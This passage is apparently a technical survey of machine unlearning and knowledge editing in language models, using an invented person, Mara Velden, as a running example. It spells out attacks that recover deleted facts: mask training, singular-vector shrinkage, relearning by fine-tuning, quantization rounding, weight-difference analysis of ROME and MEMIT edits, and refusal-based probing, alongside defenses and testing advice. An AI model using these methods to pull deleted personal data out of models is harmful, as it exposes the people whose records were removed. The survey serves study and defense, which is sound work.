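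However, the reversal rate can overstate how often a fact is recovered. CounterFact's replacement answers start out unlikely, so almost anything that disables an edit will make the original answer more probable than the replacement again, even if the model gives the original a low probability. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of only 0.045. Its top token may often have been some other word, so the match in top tokens doesn't always mean that a fact came back.

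These edits also replaced facts instead of deleting them. An Empty Response edit that makes the model say "dummy" also forces a new answer into the output, so a mask might switch off that edit just as easily. Fact Erasure has no new answer to amplify, so the result may not apply to it.

### Undoing an edit without the original model

Training the mask required the unedited model, and anyone who has that can ask it where Mara Velden works. An attack that needs only the edited model is a greater threat. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one that undoes chosen edits and is designed to leave the others in place.

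Their method first splits the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

$$\hat W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the size of piece $k$, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the column and row that make it up. Earlier work had found that edits are concentrated in the largest pieces, so deleting those pieces crudely reverses every edit at once. Jiang and colleagues used the resulting model as a guide. They trained numbers between 0 and 1 to shrink individual entries of the largest pieces until the model's predictions for the chosen facts resembled the guide's. A penalty discouraged changes at every token except the last one in the subject's name. The person reversing the edit supplies the subject and the relation, but doesn't need to know the old answer.

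They edited 100 facts from CounterFact in each model and then reversed 50 of the edits. *Agreement* is the percentage of prompts on which two models have the same most likely next token. The table shows agreement with the original model for the 50 reversed edits, and with the edited model for the 50 that were meant to stay.

| Model and editing method | Chosen facts, before reversal | Chosen facts, after reversal | Other edits preserved |
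|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 21 | 96 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 31 | 84 | 90 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 28 | 76 | 84 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 47 | 82 | 84 |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 24 | 62 | 70 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 21 | 59 | 55 |

Reversal worked less well on MEMIT, probably because MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers. Simply deleting the largest pieces restored the chosen facts about as often as the selective method did, so an attacker who doesn't care about the other edits can use the simpler method. Jiang and colleagues optimized the reversal on reworded prompts, but it also moved the models' predictions much closer to the original on the prompts used for the edits.

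Agreement on one token isn't the same as recovering a private answer, and these edits were also replacements. To test whether the first token is enough to recover a longer answer, Jiang and colleagues forced edited models to start with the original model's first token and let them continue for up to ten tokens. Between 37 and 57 percent of the later tokens matched the original's. Many of those tokens were ordinary prose, so the figure is weak evidence of whether "mv" would recover the rest of an e-mail address.

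### Nineteen methods and three attacks

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, applied a wider range of attacks to personal data. They trained Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, on news articles and on questions about people in the Enron e-mails, each with a private detail as its answer. Then they applied 19 unlearning methods to a fifth of the private details and measured how often the model still gave the exact string. They tried three ways of getting it:

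- **Direct question:** the tester asks for a named person's detail, such as an e-mail address.
- **In-context examples:** the tester puts several answered questions of the same kind into the prompt before asking. This requires no access to the weights.
- **Fine-tuning:** the tester trains the model briefly on 50 examples and then asks.

The table gives the recovery rates, in percent, for eight of the methods. DPO trains the model to prefer a substitute reply to the private answer, IDK trains it to say that it doesn't know, and random mapping trains it to give answers that belong to other questions.

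| Model | Direct question | In-context examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5 | 29.9 | 60.6 |
| Retrained without private data | 0.0 | 5.0 | 13.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.3 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 56.8 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 30.6 | 66.0 |
| Task vectors | 2.9 | 12.7 | 66.1 |
| WHP | 1.6 | 22.7 | 66.7 |
| IDK | 16.7 | 32.6 | 67.7 |
| Random mapping | 30.7 | 38.1 | 25.9 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 |

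After DPO, in-context examples brought recovery back to the original model's level and fine-tuning raised it to 66 percent, although direct questions alone would have made the edit look completely successful. NPO prevented recovery with in-context examples but not with fine-tuning. For 15 of the 19 methods, fine-tuning recovered at least 50 percentage points more than direct questions did. The original model answered only 14.5 percent of the direct questions but gave 60.6 percent of the details after fine-tuning, so direct questions had missed most of what it stored.

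If the fifty examples included people from the test, they could have retaught the model some of the answers, but too few to explain rates this high. The published percentages are consistent with a set of about 820 deleted details, and 50 would be only 6 percent of those.

The retrained model provides the more important comparison. It recovered 13.1 percent after fine-tuning, although it wasn't trained on the private data in this experiment. Some of that is probably guessing from the usual pattern of a company's addresses. Llama's earlier training data may also have included the Enron e-mails. The NPO model recovered 56.8 percent after the same amount of fine-tuning, three passes through the examples, which is strong evidence that it retained private data. The RMU model recovered 18.3 percent after ten passes. The retrained model might also have reached that rate with ten passes, so the figure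 doesn't show that the RMU model retained any private data. RMU also damaged the model, lowering its score on questions about the news from 27.4 to 8.4.

The same control changes the conclusion on GPT-2 Large. The model retrained without the data gave 35.2 percent of the details after in-context examples and 42.1 percent after fine-tuning, compared with 39.0 and 46.7 percent for the original model. An unlearned model that gives 40 percent after fine-tuning therefore reveals no more than a model that never trained on the data, although it would look like a serious failure without the control.

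Chen and colleagues repeated part of the study on the birthplaces and dates of birth of TOFU's invented authors. After unlearning with gradient ascent or IDK, direct questions and in-context examples recovered no facts. Fine-tuning recovered 26 and 27 percent of the deleted facts, compared with 2 percent for the retrained model. The fine-tuning may have retaught some of these facts, because the deleted set contained only about 84. If it again used 50 examples, they could have included many of the deleted facts. Reteaching would also help explain why fine-tuning recovered only 9 and 7 percent of the private facts that the unlearning hadn't targeted.

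### How deep the changes go, and where they spread

To find out why fine-tuning works so well, Chen and colleagues compared the hidden states of the original and unlearned models at each of Llama's 28 layers. They used centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of hidden states have the same structure. For NPO, the score stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 and then fell sharply. For RMU, it had fallen to 0.83 by layer 20. Chen and colleagues call the NPO pattern *shallow forgetting*, in which training changes the last steps toward the answer and leaves most of the computation unchanged.

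The score describes the hidden states as a whole, so it could hardly change even if the model lost one person's address. A better test of the explanation is to alter the middle layers deliberately. Chen and colleagues trained a model to move its hidden states back toward those of the base model, which hadn't yet seen the private data. When they started at layer 20, fine-tuning recovered 34 percent of the deleted details, compared with 48 percent when they started at layer 16 and 49 percent at layer 24. The starting layer evidently matters, but starting earlier didn't always help. The technique also needs a copy of the model from before it learned the data, which a company won't have if the model learned Mara Velden's address during its main training run.

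Unlearning some people's private details suppressed other people's to about the same degree. After unlearning that combined gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained text, direct questions recovered less than half a percent of the targeted details, and less than half a percent of the private details that were not targeted. Fine-tuning recovered 53.1 percent of the targeted details and 53.3 percent of the others.

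Chen and colleagues then looked for what determined how much the edit affected each untargeted detail. They compared the drop in the detail's log-probability with its *gradient*, the direction in which training on that detail would push the weights. After gradient ascent, details whose gradients resembled those of the targeted group tended to lose the most probability, with a correlation of $r = 0.73$. For NPO, the correlation was 0.55. A person's position in the network of who e-mailed whom did not predict the drop ($r = -0.04$).

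So deleting Mara Velden's e-mail address could damage the record of a stranger with a similar address more than that of Jonas Reik, who shares her office. A tester who checked only her colleagues for side effects might miss the damage. For the same reason, the related facts in a multi-hop test are not necessarily the most exposed to side effects.

### Relearning and reteaching

If a tester fine-tunes the edited model on a page that gives Mara Velden's employer, the model will learn the employer again whether or not any trace of it was left in the weights, which is called *reteaching*. In *relearning*, the training text doesn't contain the answer, and the model recovers it from what remains in its weights.

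Some published tests can't distinguish a fact that is gone from one that is only suppressed. *BLADE* (2026), for example, fine-tunes unlearned models for one pass over the TOFU facts they were meant to forget, and reports that both its own method and PDU did worse afterward. This result is useful to a developer who expects to train on the same data again, but it doesn't show that the facts were still in the weights, because a model that had never seen TOFU's authors would also learn about them from this training.

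*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, by Deeb and Roger, introduced the design that later studies have built on. They divided the deleted facts into two groups, retrained the model on one and tested it on the other. To apply this test to employers, a researcher would delete 200 people's workplaces from the model, retrain it on 150 of them, and ask about the remaining 50, including Mara Velden's. The 150 workplaces don't reveal hers, so if the retrained model names her employer, that fact must still have been in the weights, barring a lucky guess.

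The argument assumes that the two groups are independent. It would fail for work e-mail addresses that follow one company's pattern, and the retrained model in *PrivUn* probably used such patterns to produce some addresses it hadn't seen. Retraining a reference model in the same way shows how much these patterns contribute.

Studies since 2024 have mostly confirmed that suppressed facts return after further training, using text related to those facts to varying degrees. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods had reduced accuracy to below 0.4 (guessing would give 0.35). Training on similar but distinct data raised it above 0.45 after one pass and to about 0.5 after five. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed below 0.4. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that target knowledge returned in most unlearned versions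 of Llama 3.2 even after retraining on benign data. *BLUR* (2025) varied how closely the training text was related to the forgotten material. Even loosely related text had some effect, which increased with the overlap.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) is an exception. Its method, JensUn, removed facts on five topics, and the researchers retrained the model on two of them. On the other three, the model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Retraining on ten of the Salem questions brought back one of the ten others. These rates are low, though they rose with training, and a few correct answers could be guesses. Another method in the paper, designed to resist relearning, reached 58 percent after retraining on benign data.

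Comparing methods by how much accuracy rises during retraining can also mislead. If one edited model goes from 25 to 50 percent accuracy and another from 45 to 50, the second has the smaller rise only because it had forgotten less to begin with. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore saves each model at several points during unlearning, attacks every saved version with the held-out design, and compares versions that started from nearly the same accuracy.

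### Editing the embeddings

Most of the edits described so far change feed-forward layers but not the *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that this is partly why relearning is easy. The embedding for "Hogwarts", for example, already holds some information about Harry Potter.

Their module, EMBER, collects the tokens in 300 sentences about a concept and 300 neutral ones. It breaks the tokens' embeddings down into directions that small groups of tokens share, and identifies the directions that belong to the concept. Then it subtracts them:

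$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i\in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $F$ is the set of concept directions $z_i$, and $Y_{i,t}$ measures how much of direction $i$ the embedding contains. The number $\delta$ sets the strength of the edit. EMBER changes at most 0.14 percent of the vocabulary for each concept, and developers can combine it with a method that edits other layers.

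Suslik and colleagues tested it on 18 public concepts, including World War II and baseball. For the relearning test, they fine-tuned each edited model for two passes over paragraphs about the deleted concept, leaving out any text that directly answered the test questions. The table gives accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25 percent. CRISP suppresses internal features that respond to the concept, and SNMF removes concept directions from the feed-forward weights.

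| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, after erasure | Llama 3.1 8B, after relearning | Gemma 2 2B, after erasure | Gemma 2 2B, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | – | 73.3 | – |
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 43.4 | 56 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 29.9 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 32.9 | 55 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 29.2 | 42 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 37.7 | about 44 |

On Llama, RMU scored at chance with or without EMBER, so the test questions showed no difference between the two models. After relearning, their scores differed by 23 points. Before relearning, SNMF with EMBER looked slightly worse than either RMU model, but it recovered the least afterward.

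The paragraphs didn't state the answers, but they were about the same concept, and facts about one concept are less independent of each other than the workplaces of strangers. A model may infer some answers from the text or get better at answering the questions. There is also no Llama trained without text about World War II to use as a reference. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute rates because every model trained on the same text.

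The lower rates with EMBER could also mean either that the edit removed information or that it altered the vectors for the most important words in the relearning text, making the text harder for the model to use. Suslik and colleagues found that edited models were most often incoherent when a prompt contained words specific to the concept, such as "romantic" for a model edited to remove Valentine's Day.

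They also point out that an attacker could get around the edit by copying Gemma's unchanged output vectors back into the input. This is possible because Gemma originally uses the same vectors to read tokens and to produce them, and EMBER changes only the copy used for reading. It wouldn't work on models that have separate vectors for the two jobs.

EMBER is unlikely to suit Mara Velden's case because it needs tokens that are mainly associated with the concept being deleted, as "Hogwarts" is. Her name probably splits into fragments that occur in thousands of other names. Suslik and colleagues also acknowledge that the embeddings may be the wrong place to edit for narrow or rare concepts.

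### When rounding brings a fact back

A model can recover deleted information without any training at all. Developers often compress a model by *quantization*, which rounds its weights to a smaller set of values. A 4-bit format has only 16 values available for each group of weights. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the formula for evenly spaced values:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w-w_{\min}}{\Delta}\right)+w_{\min}$$

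The rounding step $\Delta$ is the distance between neighboring values that a weight can be rounded to, and $w_{\min}$ is the smallest weight. Suppose the step is 0.1 and these values include 0.3 and 0.4. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.312 to 0.318, both round to 0.3 and the change disappears. A change to 0.36 would survive, because 0.36 rounds to 0.4.

Unlearning by retraining usually makes tiny changes to many weights. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports changes of around $10^{-6}$ per weight in Llama 3.1 8B, while the 4-bit rounding step is about $8.4\times10^{-4}$, or about 840 times larger. Most weights therefore round to the same values they would have had without the unlearning, so the rounded model resembles a rounded copy of the original, including its private data.

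*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) first reported that quantization can restore forgotten knowledge. In its opening example, the model's retention of that knowledge returned to about 89 percent. More recent results vary. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, knowledge came back with every gradient-based method, but the measured gain was only 0.06 to 0.07. The unlearning from *KUDA* (2026), a method that shifts hidden states, largely persisted at both 8 and 4 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised a model's score on forgotten news stories by 9.4 points to 28.8, but lowered its score on forgotten books by 5.4 points to 25.5.

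A ROME edit changes only one matrix, so each weight in that matrix should move further than it would if the same total change were spread over the entire model. The rounding done in quantization may therefore be less likely to undo the edit. This is only an expectation, but it is easy to check because quantization needs no special prompts or training data. A company that plans to release a 4-bit version of its model has reason to test that version as well as the one it edited.

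### When nothing comes back

If the edited model recovers the fact after retraining, that is strong evidence that the fact was only suppressed, as long as the procedure doesn't supply the answer and a reference model doesn't recover it equally often. Replies that didn't reveal the fact before retraining can't outweigh this evidence, however many there are.

A failed attempt to recover a fact shows only that one procedure didn't work within the time allowed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that one model took 280 training steps to recover a removed ability when a scale setting was 1, but 25 steps when it was 32, with the same batches of training data and range of learning rates. A tester who stopped after 100 steps would have passed the model at the first setting and failed it at the second.

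The speed of recovery is hard to interpret even when compared with a control. In the same paper, researchers scrubbed information about one category of text from BERT, an older language model, until its accuracy on that category was 53 percent, close to chance. The scrubbed model relearned the category in about 252 updates, while a model with random weights needed more than 1,000. The scrubbing may have left something behind, or the scrubbed model may have learned faster because it was a better model, since it was still 96 percent accurate on the material it was meant to keep, compared with 34 percent for the random one.

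A reference model is a fairer control, and *UNO* (2025) used one to test the unlearning of image generators. On handwritten digits, all the unlearned models produced the forgotten digit less often after retraining than the control did. On photographs of faces, one type of model regained the forgotten attribute more readily than its control, which is evidence that it had retained information. The slower relearning on digits suggests that the unlearning added an obstacle, because a model that had merely lost the information should relearn about as fast as one that never had it. Another attacker may find a way past that obstacle, so the digit result is not clear evidence of removal.

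## Can the edit itself show what was removed?

An edit can hide Mara Velden's employer from every prompt and still reveal that someone edited information about her. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights in March and an edited version in June. Anyone who kept the March weights can subtract them from the June weights. If the company changed nothing else, the difference contains only the edits.

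Many people could have both versions. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that users of open-weight models often save old copies, for instance for fine-tuning. An attacker who queried the model before the deletion may have saved its output probabilities. Companies also keep old versions for auditing and for undoing bad updates, a practice that *TRACE* (2026) treats as a risk in itself.

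The March model still contains the name of Velden's employer, so anyone who has the model could ask it where she works. But an attacker would first have to think of asking about her. If the company deleted facts about 100 people, an attacker can use the comparison to pick those 100 out of millions and see which facts somebody wanted to hide.

### Finding the person in the weight change

Sun and colleagues built an attack on ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit that begins by identifying the subjects of the edits. ROME adds $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ to one matrix. If the attacker multiplies this change, $\Delta W$, by $C$, the two copies of $C$ cancel:

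$$\Delta W\,C = \Lambda\,k_*^\top$$

Every row of the result is a multiple of $k_*$, the key that ROME computed from the subject's name. The attacker doesn't need to know the new answer, because it affects only $\Lambda$, which sets the size and sign of each row.

In a two-dimensional example, let Mara Velden's key be $(2, 1)$ and let $\Lambda = (-2, 1)$. Then

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W\,C=\begin{pmatrix}-4&-2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

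Both rows of the last matrix are multiples of $(2, 1)$. The attacker puts each candidate's name into a generic prompt, such as "The mother tongue of Mara Velden is", and records the key that the March model computes. Her key is $(1.9, 1.1)$, which differs slightly from $(2, 1)$ because the prompt is different, and Jonas Reik's is $(1, 2)$. The cosine similarity with $(2, 1)$, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, is 0.998 for her and 0.80 for him. Without the multiplication by $C$, the attacker would have picked Reik, because the rows of $\Delta W$ are multiples of his key.

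MEMIT edits many facts at once, but its change has the same weakness. In the notation used earlier for MEMIT, it can be rewritten as

$$\Delta W\,C_0 = R\,(I + K_1^\top C_0^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^\top$$

Each row is now a mixture of the edited subjects' keys, and together the rows span the same space as those keys. The *rank* of the change, which is the number of independent directions it contains, normally equals the number of edits, $N$. The attacker finds $N$ perpendicular directions $V_N$ that span the space and scores each candidate's key $k$ by

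$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_N^\top k\rVert}{\lVert k\rVert}$$

This is the fraction of the key's length that lies within the space. The $N$ candidates with the highest scores are the attacker's guesses.

### Finding the question and the answer

The attacker now knows that the company edited something about Mara Velden, but not whether it was her employer, her address or her date of birth. To find out, the attacker tries a list of prompts about her on both models and measures the entropy $H$ of the next token. A replacement edit makes one answer nearly certain, so entropy should fall most on the prompt that the editor used. The score for each prompt is

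$$\frac{H_{\text{before}}-H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{after}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If entropy falls from 3 to 0.1 for "Mara Velden works at", the score is about 29. If it falls from 4 to 3.2 for "Mara Velden was born in", the score is 0.25. The attacker then puts the highest-scoring prompts to the old model and collects its answers.

Sun and colleagues tested batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits with MEMIT and AlphaEdit on GPT-J, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters). The attacker had about 2,000 candidate subjects and 1,000 candidate prompts. Across all batch sizes, the attack identified 93 to 100 percent of the edited subjects. The table gives the results for 100 MEMIT edits, in percent.

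| Data and model | Subjects identified | True prompt in top 20 | Original answer within 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 95 | 99 | 78 |
| CounterFact, Llama 3 | 99 | 94 | 74 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5 | 94 | 97 | 81 |
| zsRE, GPT-J | 99 | 83 | 62 |
| zsRE, Llama 3 | 99 | 76 | 42 |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5 | 98 | 55 | 65 |

On zsRE, the attack on Qwen recovered more answers than prompts, probably because a wrong prompt can still lead to the right answer. For example, "Mara Velden is employed by" would lead to the same answer as "Mara Velden works at".

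For single ROME edits, the attack identified the subject every time, but each combination of model and dataset was tested on only five edits. With five successes out of five, the true success rate could still be as low as 55 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Across all three models and both datasets, the attack succeeded on all 30 edits, which is more convincing.

The attack shows that the update leaks information about what the company deleted. The percentages above don't measure how much information survives in the edited model, because the answers come from the old model. The attack could succeed even if the edit had removed every trace of Northgate Clinic from the new weights.

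### What the attacker needs

The attack requires both sets of weights, knowledge of the editing method and its settings, and candidate lists that contain the right person and the right prompt. The list of people is the easiest of these to get. When Sun and colleagues enlarged it to 10 million names from the film database IMDb, the share of subjects identified fell by at most three percentage points. For their main tests, they estimated $C$ from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, but about 100 samples were enough to attack MEMIT.

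The attack also worked when the versions compared were several rounds of edits apart. After as many as ten rounds of 100 edits each, the total change still exposed at least 94 percent of the subjects. But these versions differed only by edits. If a company also retrained the model between releases, many more weights would change, and the edits would be harder to isolate.

An attacker who can see only the output probabilities of both models does less well. Sun and colleagues put every candidate's name into one generic prompt and picked those whose predictions had changed the most. With 100 edits, this identified 43 to 96 percent of the subjects, depending on the model, data and editing method. Jiang and colleagues describe earlier research that uses only the edited model to infer the edited relation and the new answer.

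### When an edit raises uncertainty

All of these edits replaced one answer with another. Deletion edits may behave differently, because the prompt-recovery step relies on falling entropy. An Empty Response edit that makes "dummy" almost certain should be as easy to find as a replacement. Fact Erasure may instead spread the lost probability over many tokens and raise the entropy, which is what the max-entropy defense is designed to do.

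The failures that Sun and colleagues report suggest what would happen. When their edits conflicted with the statistics in $C$ and made the model less certain, the true prompt ranked between 700th and 1,000th out of 1,000.

That wouldn't necessarily protect the prompt. An attacker who expects a deletion could look for the largest change in entropy in either direction, and a prompt ranked last would stand out as much as one ranked first. Sun and colleagues didn't test this version of the score. Uncertainty also affects only the search for the prompt. The search for the person uses keys, which are the same under every objective, so it would probably expose Mara Velden's name whichever objective was used.

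### Hiding the edit among decoys

Sun and colleagues propose a defense called *subspace camouflage*, which mixes the keys of unrelated real subjects into the update. The editor replaces the true keys $K$ with

$$\tilde K = K + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert K\rVert}{\lVert K_{\text{decoy}}\rVert}\,K_{\text{decoy}}$$

and recalculates the weight change so that it has the same effect on the true keys but its rows lie in the space of the mixed ones. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the disguise. In the two-dimensional example, a decoy key of $(-1, 2)$ with $\alpha = 1$ gives a mixed key of $(1, 3)$. Mara Velden's similarity to it is 0.75 and Jonas Reik's is 0.99, so the attacker would suspect him.

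The table shows the results for 100 MEMIT edits of CounterFact facts in Llama 3. The mean rank is the average position of the true subjects on the attacker's list of about 2,000. A perfect attack would give 50.5 and random guessing about 1,000.

| $\alpha$ | Mean rank of true subjects | Edits that worked | Correct answers about decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 95% | 51% |
| 3 | 206 | 96% | 43% |
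| 5 | 394 | 96% | 36% |
| 7 | 634 | 91% | 23% |

At $\alpha = 5$, the edits work as well as before and the true subjects are much harder to find, though the attacker still does better than chance. But this protection causes errors about the decoys. If Jonas Reik were a decoy, the company would be protecting his colleague by making the model less reliable about Reik.

The disguise was weaker on zsRE. At $\alpha = 3$, the mean rank was only 162 and 88 percent of the edits worked. At $\alpha = 4$, the mean rank rose only to 176, while the share of edits that worked fell to 59 percent. Single ROME edits were also hard to hide. Even at $\alpha = 9$, the true subject ranked 17th on average on CounterFact and 30th on zsRE, so a list of the top 20 candidates would often include it.

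Sun and colleagues prove that an attacker who studies only the structure of the weight change can't tell whether the editor used decoys. But the edit still has to change the answer to "Mara Velden works at". Someone who suspected that the company had deleted employers could try that prompt on both models with every name on the list and compare their answers. Sun and colleagues tested the defense against output comparisons only with a generic prompt.

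### Comparing models after perfect deletion

Low-rank edits make the comparison easy, but a deletion can leak information even if the company retrains the model from scratch. Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* with a system that reveals the sum of its records. If a clinic published its total payroll before and after deleting Mara Velden's record, the difference would be her salary, although neither total alone reveals it. They also show that an attacker can completely recover a deleted sentence from simple language models that predict each word from the previous one or two.

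Wu and colleagues applied the idea to Llama 2 and a smaller model, Phi-1.5. They trained each model on a full dataset, then went back to the starting weights and trained it again without a tenth of the data. The new model is therefore exactly the reference model that defines removal. The attacker knows the first part of each deleted text and combines the two models' predictions for the next token:

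$$\log q = \log p_{\text{new}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{old}}-\log p_{\text{new}})$$

A value of $w$ above 1 exaggerates what the old model learned from the deleted text. Suppose the old model gives "Harbour" a probability of 0.30 and "Northgate" 0.20, while the new one gives them 0.30 and 0.02. With $w = 2$, the score $q$ is proportional to $p_{\text{old}}^2/p_{\text{new}}$, or 0.30 for "Harbour" and 2.0 for "Northgate". The score therefore favors "Northgate", whereas greedy decoding from the old model alone would produce "Harbour". Because the formula can also favor absurd tokens that have almost no probability under either model, the attack ignores any token that is far less probable under the old model than that model's top token.

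The table gives the share of deleted texts whose remainder the attacker reproduced exactly, in percent.

| Data | Phi-1.5, old model only | Phi-1.5, both models | Llama 2, old model only | Llama 2, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 10.1 | 22.4 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU | 7.0 | 12.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP texts | 6.9 | 19.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The new model alone never reproduced more than 1.3 percent. The old model accounts for much of the leakage, but comparing it with the new model adds 2.5 to 12.3 percentage points. In a test with 100 deleted records of invented patients, the attacker knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. The attacker recovered 14 percent of the records from the old model alone, 21 percent from both models together, and none from the new model alone.

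The gains were smaller when Wu and colleagues used approximate unlearning methods such as NPO, apparently because those methods had damaged the new model and made the comparison less clear. *TRACE* uses a different comparison, which works well on such methods and doesn't need the beginning of the text. It looks for tokens whose embeddings changed, since those are likely to occur in the deleted text, and assembles them into sentences that the old model predicts much better than the new one. When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had unlearned eight TOFU items at a time, the attack reconstructed at least 90 percent of them word for word, compared with 71 to 73 percent for 128 items. Rounding the unlearned model to 4 bits made almost no difference on MUSE.

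Exact retraining made this attack much less successful, though the attack still reconstructed a few texts. ROME and MEMIT don't change the embeddings, so searching for tokens whose embeddings changed wouldn't work on their edits, but an attacker could still search the whole vocabulary. On a small model, that version of the attack needed only the two models' token probabilities and reconstructed 55 percent of the deleted texts, compared with 76 percent for the full version.

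### Finding the topic without the old model

A company could try to prevent these comparisons by never releasing the old model. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that the new model's replies alone can reveal what was removed. Many unlearning methods make a model refuse certain questions. If the model names the employers of Jonas Reik and everyone else in Corbury but says "I don't know" when asked about Mara Velden's, the refusal suggests that her information was removed.

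The attacker sees only text replies and has a collection of questions that the model was meant to keep answering. The attack removes the names from those questions to make templates, then tries different names in them. It keeps a running estimate of how likely each name is to be one the model was edited to forget, raises the estimate after a refusal, and sends more queries about the names with the highest estimates. It gives less weight to templates that produce refusals for every name. At the end, the attack asks an equal number of questions about each of the top names, then puts those with the highest estimates back into the templates to reconstruct the forgotten prompts.

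Au and colleagues tested three models, three unlearning methods and three datasets. The attack identified the forgotten subject in every run and recovered between 86 and 95 percent of the forgotten prompts, depending on the dataset. On TOFU, it used 5,000 of about 804,000 possible queries. However, all the runs on a dataset had the same target, so the perfect score covers only three subjects. A reconstructed prompt counted as correct if it was on the right topic, even if it asked for a different fact. Between 32 and 42 percent of the reconstructed prompts were wrong even by that standard. When a TOFU model had forgotten two authors, the attack always ranked both above everyone else, but often got the number of forgotten authors wrong.

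The clearest case is NPO applied to PISTOL, a dataset of relations between invented companies. The model's replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, yet the attack reconstructed 96.1 percent of the prompts. Sometimes the prompt itself is sensitive. If a medical assistant refuses only when a question links a certain patient to HIV treatment, the refusal reveals the connection.

The attack depends on whether the deleted person also appears in questions the model still answers, and whether the refusals stand out. Making the model refuse more questions would hide the target better but make the model less useful. Au and colleagues suggest aiming for a model whose replies don't show which questions it was trained to forget, but they leave designing such a defense to later work.

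### Concealment without removal

Au and colleagues conclude that suppressing an answer and concealing the target are different security properties. Removing information is also different from concealing what was removed. Retraining removed the deleted texts from Wu and colleagues' models as completely as the definition requires, but comparing the retrained models with the old ones helped to expose those texts. Error Injection can conceal the target without removing the information. The model gives a false answer, so an outsider has no refusal to notice, but the earlier attacks on hidden states still recovered nearly every true answer.

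Gao and colleagues also distinguish hiding that a deletion took place from hiding what was deleted. Readers of a redacted document can see that someone removed text without knowing what it said. A company could accept people knowing that it had deleted something from its model, but it would need a method that protects the deleted record from people who compare versions. *Differential privacy*, which trains a model so that no single record has much influence on it, can provably do this if its settings are strict enough. It usually makes the model considerably less accurate for the same amount of data. Wu and colleagues tried a related approach, adding noise to training without a formal guarantee. The amount of noise that removed most of the attacker's advantage left Phi-1.5 barely better on the retained texts than before it had trained on them.

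## How should a removal test be built and reported?

If a company says only that it has "deleted" Mara Velden's e-mail address from a model, nobody can check the claim, because it could mean that ordinary users no longer see the address or that nobody who downloads the weights can recover it. A tester therefore needs a claim specific enough for a test to disprove, and should write it down before seeing any of the edited model's replies.

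### The claim and the attacker

A testable claim specifies the fact, the version of the model, what the attacker has and how much effort the attacker may use. For a downloadable model, the claim might be that someone with the weights, 1,000 sampled replies and 500 steps of training on text about other people recovers Velden's address from the edited model no more often than from a reference model. For a model that the company runs on its own servers, the claim can assume that the attacker has no access to the weights and cannot train the model, but it no longer holds if the weights leak. No claim of this kind covers someone who kept the unedited version.

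The tester should also fix the sampling settings, the number of guesses and the pass mark in advance. A tester who chooses the pass mark afterwards can easily set it just above the model's score.

### What the model knew

The next step is to test whether the original model knew the fact. In *Confess What You Know* (2026), the model itself lists what it knows about TOFU's invented authors. Dropping answers it couldn't reliably reproduce cut one list from 757 questions to 300, and the shorter list agreed better with the facts the model had been trained on.

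A wrong answer to a direct question is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, because fine-tuning can recover much more than direct questions do, as it did with Chen and colleagues' original model. The tester should therefore also run every planned attack on the unedited model. If no attack recovers a fact from that model, the report should call the fact untestable, not removed.

When a company has to delete whole documents, the tester also needs a list of the facts in them. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces LUCID, which builds this list automatically. LUCID converts both the text to be forgotten and the text to be kept into subject–relation–object triples and deletes every triple that appears in both. It then gives a language model each remaining triple, along with the passage it came from, and has the model write roughly four questions about it. Jiang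 and colleagues applied LUCID to the news articles and books in the MUSE benchmark.

| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Facts found in the text to be forgotten | 24,763 | 41,123 |
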